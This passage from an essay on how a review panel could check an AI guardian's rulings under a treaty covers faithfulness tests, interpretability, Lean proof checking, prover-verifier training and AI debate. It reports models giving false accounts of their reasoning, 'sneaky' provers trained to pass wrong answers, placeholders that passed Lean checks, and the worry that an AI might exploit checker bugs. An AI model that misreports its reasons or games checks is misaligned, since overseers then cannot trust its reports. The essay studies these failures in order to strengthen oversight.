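| Same three models, four candidates | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both for an unmentioned candidate | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | No |
| Three other models, four candidates | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both for the rejected candidate | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | No |
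| Original three models, six candidates | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both for the rejected candidate | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | No |
| Original three models, six candidates | Irrelevant sentence for the rejected candidate or for an unmentioned one | 36 | 9 | 4.00 | Yes |

The odds ratio of 3.57 is some evidence that the stated reasons mattered, and it did not depend on any single model. But it comes from about 380 cases, and the missing fact changed the choice only about five percentage points more often than an irrelevant sentence did. It may have changed so few choices because the rejected candidates had other faults, in which case the stated objections could still be true. Rastogi designed the experiment to test a comparison with an unmentioned candidate. That comparison failed in the four-candidate trials, and it held up with six candidates only because of one model.

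In the strongest result, an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when it was about the candidate the model had named than when it was about one the model had ignored. The named candidate was probably the runner-up, and almost any change may tip a close decision. A panel that changed the guardian's file and got a different ruling would need to rule out this explanation before concluding that it had found the real reason.

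In about 32% of the models' specific objections, the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. A guardian would presumably make fewer such mistakes than these small models, but a reviewer could find one by reading the file, without any experiment.

Rastogi also found faults in the software that read the models' answers. In 17% of the responses Rastogi could check, an early version had recorded the model's choice as a candidate the model had just rejected. Without the correction, Rastogi would have reported six significant results instead of four. A treaty authority that tested thousands of rulings automatically would have to audit its testing software as well as the guardian.

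### Training models to give their real reasons

Developers can also reward a model for explaining itself faithfully. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a stray word or somebody's opinion into questions and recorded whether this changed the model's answer. They then rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion that had changed the answer and for leaving out one that had not. The correlation between what changed the answers and what the explanations mentioned rose from almost zero before training to 0.664 afterwards, where 1 would be perfect.

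In a separate experiment, models were trained only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became much better at this but still left the insertions out of their explanations. A model can therefore have usable information about what changed its answer and still omit it from the reasons it gives.

Cheah and colleagues tested only two small models, and training on stray words did little to improve explanations about opinions, and vice versa. Before training began, they recorded which insertions affected the models' decisions. Training may have changed the decisions to fit those records, which would make the explanations look more faithful than they were. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) studied outdated records and found that explanations kept up with a model's changing behaviour when at least about 70% of the training labels matched its current behaviour,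 but not at 60%. Anyone training a guardian this way would have to keep testing, throughout training, what changes its rulings.

The improvement may also be limited to the kind of test used in training. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded reasoning that let another model predict how an answer would change if the question were altered. Prediction accuracy rose by 35 points when the alteration was a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only two points for more general changes. The benefit did not extend to cues that argued against an answer.

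Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, got broader results by collecting thousands of odd behaviours that arose without any planted cue. In one, the names of two inputs in a short piece of code led the model Gemma-3-27B to answer that the code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

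Karvonen and colleagues trained models on experiments like this to predict whether a given change would alter their own behaviour. The models also improved on kinds of cases absent from training, including planted cues. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This suggests the panel might learn more by asking the guardian whether particular changes would have reversed the halt than by asking for a general account of its reasons.

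Researchers still disagree about whether trained models draw on private knowledge of themselves. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices about flats, loans and holidays using randomly generated preferences, such as how much to weigh natural light against quiet. The models could report those preferences accurately, and more training improved their accuracy. According to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a model can learn to explain its own workings better than other models can, including more capable ones. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites another negative result, in which models estimated the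 randomness setting behind their own answers no better than the setting behind other models' answers.

### Testing the reasons for the halt

Suppose the guardian gave the 41 saved models as its reason for the halt and the university's concealment as its reason for the twelve-month bar. The panel's engineers could test both reasons on a copy of the guardian by changing the file.

| Change to the file | What the statement predicts | What another result would suggest |
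|---|---|---|
| Replace the saved models with climate data | The job continues | Something else was enough to halt it |
| Replace 41 unrelated files | The halt and the bar stand | The ruling was so close that any disturbance could change it |
| Change the nationalities of the three new researchers | The halt and the bar stand | Nationality affected the ruling |
| Record that the university openly declared the run | The halt stands but the bar is shorter | Concealment did not determine the length |
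| Make the researchers' earlier work less advanced | The halt and the bar stand | A forecast of what they would build affected the length |

The test with the researchers' earlier work is useful even if nobody can understand the guardian's forecasts. If the bar drops from twelve months to seven, the panel knows that the guardian considered the researchers' ability and left that out of its statement.

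Removing a single factor can fail to reveal a reason if another reason was enough by itself. If either the saved models or the hiring pattern alone would have led the guardian to halt the job, removing just one would change nothing, and a careless panel might conclude that neither mattered. The engineers would have to remove each separately and then both together. Ten possible factors give 1,024 combinations, which a computer could run easily, but 30 give more than a billion, so the panel would have to choose which to try. The university's suspicions would be a sensible place to start.

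The altered files would also have to look realistic. Few climate laboratories keep a language model's training code beside their climate data, and the guardian might treat such a file as suspicious in itself. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of real cases. The treaty authority could do the same with pairs of real jobs that differed in only one or two respects, as long as it kept records of the jobs the guardian had left alone.

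A good result across many pairs would show that the guardian's statements were usually informative, but the panel would still need to run the tests on the university's own file.

### Can engineers read the reason inside the network?

These tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network instead, and have caught at least one false explanation this way.

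*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the total while another works out the last digit exactly, and together they produce 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

Changing the numbers would probably not have exposed the false account, because both methods give the same answer to most sums. The schoolbook method also justifies the answer, since anyone can use it to confirm that the sum is 95. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add in some other way. A guardian that learned to write reasons by reading judges' opinions might likewise give the reasons a judge would have given, however it reached its decision.

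Researchers disagree about how much of a neural network people can read. Networks are made of simple units called neurons, and researchers had long thought that a typical neuron responded to unrelated concepts. The best-known example, in an image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence and that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models, though he offered this as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from the same company, Goodfire, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond.

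Other work supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found neurons as suitable for tracing a model's computations as the specially trained tools researchers used instead. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Models usually spread a fact over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was still readable.

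The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, for 23 open models, how many neurons each model needed to process each word or part of a word with little loss of accuracy. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Engineers might be able to understand any individual neuron in a guardian and still face more neurons than they could ever examine.

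Even when a model's neurons can be read, they do not by themselves show why it acted as it did. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools that describe a network's internal activity, and asked it to predict whether particular changes would alter a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output almost always described both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it caused. But when the researchers checked one tool's output for an explicit link between the two, they found it in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had altered the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had worked well in earlier tests on models deliberately trained to have an unusual behaviour.

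For the halted job, such a tool might show that the guardian's network represented the researchers' nationalities while it made its decision. That would be very little evidence that the nationalities affected the decision, because they were in the file it was reading. To find out whether they did, engineers could switch off the neurons that represent nationality and see whether the guardian would still halt the job. Shone and Dunlap ran experiments of this kind on models' factual knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow the tools to intervene, because intervening would come close to running the experiment whose result they were asking the system to predict.

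An experiment inside the network avoids the need for an artificial file, but the engineers might switch off too few neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. If the engineers missed some, the guardian could still use the researchers' nationalities through those neurons, and the panel would wrongly conclude that the nationalities hadn't mattered.

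Demand for such experiments is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely towards more immediate safety work, including finding out what drove a model's decision in a particular incident. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a transcript may leave out more of what happened.

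### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists found similar failures in people long before anyone tested a language model. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

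In choice-blindness experiments, first reported by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Rastogi reports that at most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

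Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read or heard about an experiment tended to guess the same reasons its participants gave. They concluded that the participants were often relying on common beliefs about why people do things rather than observing their own thinking. Mayne and colleagues got a similar result when they compared models with outside explainers, except that the models had a small advantage.

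John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019) that many demands for transparency hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. People accept a judge's reasons even though the judge may be unaware of prejudices or moods that affected the ruling. Zerilli and colleagues thought machines' explanations should generally resemble the practical reasons people give one another, which cite beliefs and goals rather than describe the machinery.

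They are right about the kind of explanation an appellant needs. The university wants to know about the saved models and its concealment of the run, and a list of neurons would not help it. But the psychological evidence is a poor argument for relying on a guardian's stated reasons without testing them. It shows that even sincere people can give false reasons, which supports checking people's explanations too.

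A guardian's unstated reasons could also do more damage than an official's. An official who distrusts foreign researchers affects one caseload, and colleagues with different prejudices may decide similar cases differently. A single guardian would apply the same hidden preference to every laboratory covered by the treaty. But it would be much easier to test than an official, because engineers could experiment on a copy. Asking more of the guardian is reasonable when the extra test takes little effort and the same error could recur in thousands of cases.

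Zerilli and colleagues' argument is stronger when the alternative to the guardian is a human inspectorate. If inspectors wrongly halted twice as many jobs as the guardian and misreported their reasons just as often, rejecting the guardian because its explanations were sometimes unfaithful would leave universities worse off. That comparison requires knowing how often each is wrong. The panel could check whether halts were justified by inspecting the disks, whatever reasons the guardian gave, but it would have much less evidence for checking the forecasts behind the one-year bars.

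## Can people check a decision they could not have reached themselves?

Even if a panel cannot establish what produced the guardian's decision, it may be able to tell whether the decision was right, because people can often check an answer that they could never have found.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Most people need a lot of trial and error to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check NP. Most computer scientists believe some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

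The halted job is similar. The guardian may have searched a billion files on the university's machines to find the training code, but the panel's engineers only need to know which directory to open.

This advantage works in only one direction. If the university says it has no training code, it cannot point to a directory that proves this, and the engineers would have to search everything. This is a practical reason to make the guardian prove its accusation, as the Court of Justice required of the authorities in *Kadi*. The university can still help its case by making a claim that is easy to check, such as by giving the engineers its climate model and letting them rerun an hour of the job to see whether the output matches.

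### Two mathematical results from 2026

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps never flatten the space around any point, so points that are very close together always land in different places. The conjecture was that such a map never sends two different points to the same place, however far apart they are.

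Alpöge's map works on points in three dimensions. If *u* = 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- *u*<sup>3</sup>*z* + *uy*<sup>2</sup>(1 + 3*u*)
- *y* + 3*xu*<sup>2</sup>*z* + 3*xy*<sup>2</sup>(1 + 3*u*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y* − *x*<sup>3</sup>*z*

Anyone can put (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) into the map and get (−1/4, 0, 0) both times. For the second point, for instance, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A longer but routine calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches volume, is −2 everywhere, so the map never flattens any region. Two different points still give the same output, so the conjecture is false.

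*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, describes checking the counterexample as an "extremely quick verification" of what looks like a "massive miracle". A determinant of this size could have had 1,329 other coefficients, but all of them vanish. Tao thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, although Tao was still not fully satisfied with its account of one step. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) had already confirmed the result by computer on the day of the announcement, without that explanation.

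In November Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody could check the proof by hand because it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions of the proof in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost six months to read at a page a minute without sleeping.

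Computers checked the proof much more quickly, with one independent checking program accepting all of it in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

Five days after the original proof was released, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checking programs accepted it. The original was more than 200 times as long, so a panel should be sceptical when told that a decision can only be explained at great length. But the shortest version isn't necessarily the clearest. Sernau's team also released an edition of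 about 300,000 lines that was meant to be more readable.

### Correct, but not yet understood

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most of the work of understanding why remains. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims in classical terms but doesn't prove any outright, so it is not yet a complete proof. Even the communities that certified the proof wrote that they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

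On the day of the release, Torres reports, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes predicted in Quanta Magazine that if the Lean code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. A proof checker confirms that each step is valid but does not explain the ideas behind the steps.

An official who presents the guardian's case to the panel could be in the same position as those mathematicians. Even if the evidence passes every test the engineers run, the official might be unable to answer a judge's question about what would happen in a slightly different case. That may not matter for deciding whether this particular job was a training run, but it matters more if the panel has to write a ruling that will guide other universities.

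### What the computer leaves to people

A proof checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, and that statement may be the wrong one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's two lines of Lean look like this theorem, but the statement they make is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still accepts the statement as meaningful.

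Lean would at least reject any proof of that statement, but it would accept a valid proof of a true statement that wasn't the one people cared about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of those, the code did not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

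A treaty's definitions would raise the same problem. The guardian could give the panel a valid proof that fitting the cloud network met the treaty's definition of a training run, when the university's complaint was about the definition itself. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues that AI systems should be required to put the claims that important decisions depend on into a machine-checkable form. He also warns that a valid proof can start from false premises or address a badly specified question. In one case he describes, an automated system meant to formalise an AI-discovered proof filled the gaps with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing.

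The checking program can have faults too. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, AI agents had become very effective at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that some people began to wonder whether an AI that had to prove something difficult might exploit such a bug instead of finding a valid proof. He had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Still, Lean's developers added several independent checkers. Claude wrote one of them under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked Claude's proof.

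For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checks on a copy that could not execute malicious code. An appeals panel could take similar precautions by having its own engineers copy the university's disks and test the guardian's evidence with several programs that the guardian did not write.

### How to describe a good reviewer

Computer scientists have two terms for what a reviewer needs to get right:

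- **Completeness:** when the guardian makes a correct claim and argues for it honestly, the reviewer accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the reviewer rejects every incorrect claim, however skilfully somebody argues for it.

A panel could achieve perfect completeness by upholding everything, or perfect soundness by overturning everything. Real reviewers will fall short on both, and the balance between them matters when the decision-maker is usually right. Suppose the guardian makes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and the panel accepts 95% of the correct claims and 10% of the wrong ones. The panel would catch 18 of the 20 errors but also reject 49 correct claims, so nearly three-quarters of its rejections would be mistakes.

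Soundness is also hard to measure because nobody may ever find out that a false claim fooled the panel. The treaty authority could test the panel by mixing in claims it knows to be false. Those claims would have to be about as persuasive as the guardian could make them, since a panel that catches a law student's fabrications may not catch a superintelligence's.

### Training an AI to give checkable answers

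Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, built this kind of test into the training of language models. They adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021, in which a more capable AI, the prover, tries to convince a less capable one, the verifier. They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and each round had these steps:

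1. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover in two roles, which they assign at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
3. They add the new solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data and start again with a fresh verifier.

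Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Its mistakes became subtler, such as a single wrong step in turning a sentence into an equation. The helpful prover solved more problems, and human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge flaws in that part of the study.

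The researchers also trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate of all, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. The prover trained to be checkable remained readable but solved fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), puts accuracy at about 60% for the checkable prover and 80% for the one trained only to be correct.

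If making its decisions checkable caused a similar loss of accuracy, a guardian would wrongly halt more jobs or miss more dangerous ones. Whether that was worth it would depend on how many of the extra mistakes reviewers caught.

The method also depends on the gap in capability between the prover and the verifier. It worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read, although Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. They suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check solutions at all. Nobody knows how large the gap between a human panel and a guardian would be, and experiments on school mathematics offer little guidance.

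The need for known answers is probably a bigger obstacle. The treaty authority could train a guardian this way on past halts where inspectors later learned what was on the disks, but not on most forecasts of what a barred laboratory would have built.

### Separating the decision from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn it into something people can check. Kim and Lee tried this by first training a "solver" only to give correct answers. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite the solver's work, without changing the answer, so that a small verifier would accept it. They also told a "sneaky" translator the correct answer, and it wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones.

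| Model | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's work after translation | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both right and checkable, as in the older method | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy, so the legibility tax nearly disappeared. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the separation helped, because the model in the last row had to write its proof without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain much of its poor result. They used small models, and although the translations became shorter and better organised, they did not test whether people found them easier to check.

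Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", but they mean only that its answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. The translator could write any argument that led to the solver's answer, and nobody tested whether the argument reflected how the solver had reached it. If the guardian halted the job because of the researchers' nationalities, such a translator could still write an excellent argument about the saved models, much as Secretary Ross's officials looked for the best rationale for his census question.

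This hardly matters for the halt, which the files on the disks can justify. But a translator that keeps the solver's answers also keeps its mistakes. In Kim and Lee's test, 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator had to write those up too, leaving the verifier to catch them.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

A university that accepts the evidence against it may still suspect that the guardian lets other laboratories do the same thing. The guardian could publish its rule, but that would help people evade it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using cryptography to show that an automated system treated everyone by the same rule while keeping the rule secret.

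These checks rely partly on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Before the year begins, the guardian publishes a short string of characters computed from its rule and a random key. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, but if the guardian later reveals the rule and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation. A different rule would not produce the same string, so the guardian cannot choose the rule after seeing what people have done.

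The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a claim is true without telling them anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different. The man puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers, the man is confident that the balls differ, although he still cannot see the difference and has not learned which one is red.

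With each ruling, the guardian could publish a proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data about that job, produced that result. The university could unseal its own data and check it for mistakes. If the guardian did the same for jobs it allowed, the panel could privately unseal the data for a random sample of them and look for laboratories that should have been halted. This would supply the comparison cases that were missing in *Bridges*, the facial recognition case.

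The proof shows that the guardian applied the rule consistently, but the rule could still be bad. "Halt any large job at a laboratory that employs foreign researchers" could be applied consistently and would pass the same test. The panel might ask for a further proof that the ruling would have been the same if the researchers' nationalities on file were different, but the guardian could still use a proxy for nationality, such as where the researchers studied.

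The proposal also works best when the rule is a reasonably small program. If the sealed "rule" is the whole guardian, the proof shows only that everyone faced the same enormous neural network, though this is still useful evidence that nobody altered it for one case. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than making the decision, and might not be practical for a system that large.

### The case against the university, claim by claim

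Suppose the guardian admits that its twelve-month bar depended on a forecast. Its case then consists of four claims, some of which people can check much better than others.

| Claim | Can the panel check it? |
|---|---|
| The job performed about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and its directory contained 41 saved language models. | Yes, directly. Engineers can read the logs, copy the disks and run the code. |
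| This was a training run that the treaty prohibits. | Yes, once the panel has decided what the treaty means. |
| Without a bar, there is a 30% chance that the researchers will secretly complete a prohibited model within a year. | Only by looking at the guardian's forecasts in many cases. |
| Preventing this is worth the loss of a year's research. | No. People can check the arithmetic, but no measurement can show how much each harm should count. |

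For the second claim, a computer can compare the total with the limit, but only a person with legal authority can decide whether a cloud network counts as AI. The guardian may have a better argument about this than anyone on the panel, but the panel can answer the question without being superintelligent, because it can read the treaty and hear both sides.

The forecast is harder to check, because one outcome is little evidence of whether a 30% forecast was accurate, and if the bar works there is no outcome to observe. The treaty authority could instead have the guardian make sealed forecasts about laboratories it does not bar. If the guardian gave 200 of them a 30% chance of breaking the rules, about 60 should do so. If the cases were independent, anything between roughly 47 and 73 would be consistent with the forecasts, while 100 would show that something was wrong.

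A guardian could pass this test without knowing anything about individual laboratories. If 30% of laboratories broke the rules, it could forecast a 30% chance for each one. The authority would therefore also have to check that laboratories with high forecasts broke the rules more often than those with low ones. Even then, laboratories that the guardian leaves alone may differ from those it bars. The authority could learn more by shortening some bans at random. But if the forecasts are right, this would let some dangerous projects go ahead, so it would be reasonable only where the possible harm was small.

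Forecasts of rare disasters may be impossible to test in time. The authority would need about 30,000 cases without a single occurrence to show with 95% confidence that an event happens in fewer than one case in 10,000. If the guardian barred something because of a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, its record would probably be too short to test that figure.

For the last claim, suppose that the bar would remove the risk completely and that a secretly completed model would do as much harm as losing ten years of the university's research. A 30% chance of that harm is equivalent to losing three years, so a one-year bar is worthwhile. If the harm equals only two years of lost research, the same chance is equivalent to losing about seven months, and the bar does more harm than it prevents. A second AI arguing for the university might expose a hidden assumption, but it could not discover by investigation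 how much weight the harm should get against the lost research. The states that wrote the treaty could set the weights, and the panel could then check that the guardian had used them.

The halt depends only on the first two claims, so the panel could uphold or overturn it without relying on the guardian's judgement. If the run was undeclared, the panel could also use the treaty and the evidence on the disks to justify the six-month minimum bar. Only the other six months of the bar would depend on the forecast and the weighing of harms.

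## Would a second AI arguing for the appellant help reviewers?

When the panel considers the second half of the university's one-year bar, it will have little to go on except the guardian's argument. A guardian that is good at explaining can also be good at persuading, so the panel might find a mistaken forecast as convincing as a sound one. A second AI, arguing for the university, could point out what the guardian got wrong or left out, but that would help only if the panel can tell which AI is right.

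### A convinced panel is weak evidence

In the earlier example, 20 of the guardian's 1,000 claims are wrong and the panel accepts 10% of those 20, so about 0.2% of the claims it accepts are wrong. If the guardian argues so well that the panel accepts 90% of the wrong claims, that share rises to 1.9%, hardly better than the 2% it would get by accepting every claim.

AI is already more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations with online volunteers. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. The debaters moved volunteers 8.3 points towards their side on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than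 the debaters did. In another experiment, volunteers could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered much less. Volunteers' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

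An appeals panel could cap the length of the guardian's submissions and, unlike the volunteers, would have engineers to check them. The effect on people's opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but the panel would have issued its ruling long before then.

Explanations can have a similar effect even when nobody is trying to win an argument. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not make people better at spotting wrong advice. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI were misled most often by written explanations, and people with some experience were misled most often by bar charts.

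Whether reviewers look at the evidence or at the AI's explanation may matter too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used an AI's explanations in their decisions tended to rely on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to consult the evidence. Still, a panel would be wise to read the university's logs before the guardian's account of them.

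### Judging opinions by how well they persuade

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes testing an AI judge by how persuasive its opinions are. The AI and perhaps ten ordinary human judges would write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of retired judges would decide which ones persuade them, without knowing which the AI wrote. If the AI did at least as well as the average human, Volokh would consider it good enough for the job. It could then decide real cases by drafting the best opinion for each possible result and choosing the most persuasive.

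Volokh prefers persuasiveness to correctness as a standard because lawyers disagree about which rulings are correct, and often nobody can prove who is right. He expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to skilled advocates. If an opinion does persuade them, they have accepted its reasoning, and he suggests that nobody could reasonably want more.

This is a sensible answer for an AI that argues about as well as a good lawyer. It also suits questions with no answer key, such as whether the university's cloud network counts as AI under the treaty. But the retired judges learned to resist human advocates. If a guardian could write a convincing opinion for either reading of the treaty, it would pass the test whichever reading it chose, and the panel's agreement would be little evidence of which was better. Volokh himself wants a different test for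 findings of fact, using recorded testimony in which some witnesses lie and others are honest or mistaken, so his persuasion test would not settle whether the job was a training run.

Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicted an arms race in which judges use AI-enhanced rhetoric to promote their own legitimacy and the public becomes more cynical to avoid being fooled. Cynicism would not help the panel much, because if the panel discounted everything the guardian wrote for being well written, it would reject true claims along with false ones.

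### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI to expose the first one's errors. They meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, but an appeal could follow the same procedure:

1. Both AIs receive a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
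3. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one part that the judge can see is false.

Suppose the university denied that its job had performed 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The log covers nine days, far too much for the panel to add up. The guardian would have to give a separate total for each half of the period, and the university's AI would say which half was wrong. The guardian would then split that half the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds they would be arguing about less than a second of computing. The panel would only have to check that each pair of halves added up to the total that was split, and then read one log entry. Irving and colleagues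 describe the same method for checking a count of prime numbers. The method works only if neither side can forge the log, because a debate cannot settle a fact that nobody can show to the panel.

In theory, adding a second AI to argue the other side greatly extends what a limited judge can decide. A judge who checks one side's evidence can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With ideal debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in many board games. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes a mistake. In a small first test, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose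 the pixels.

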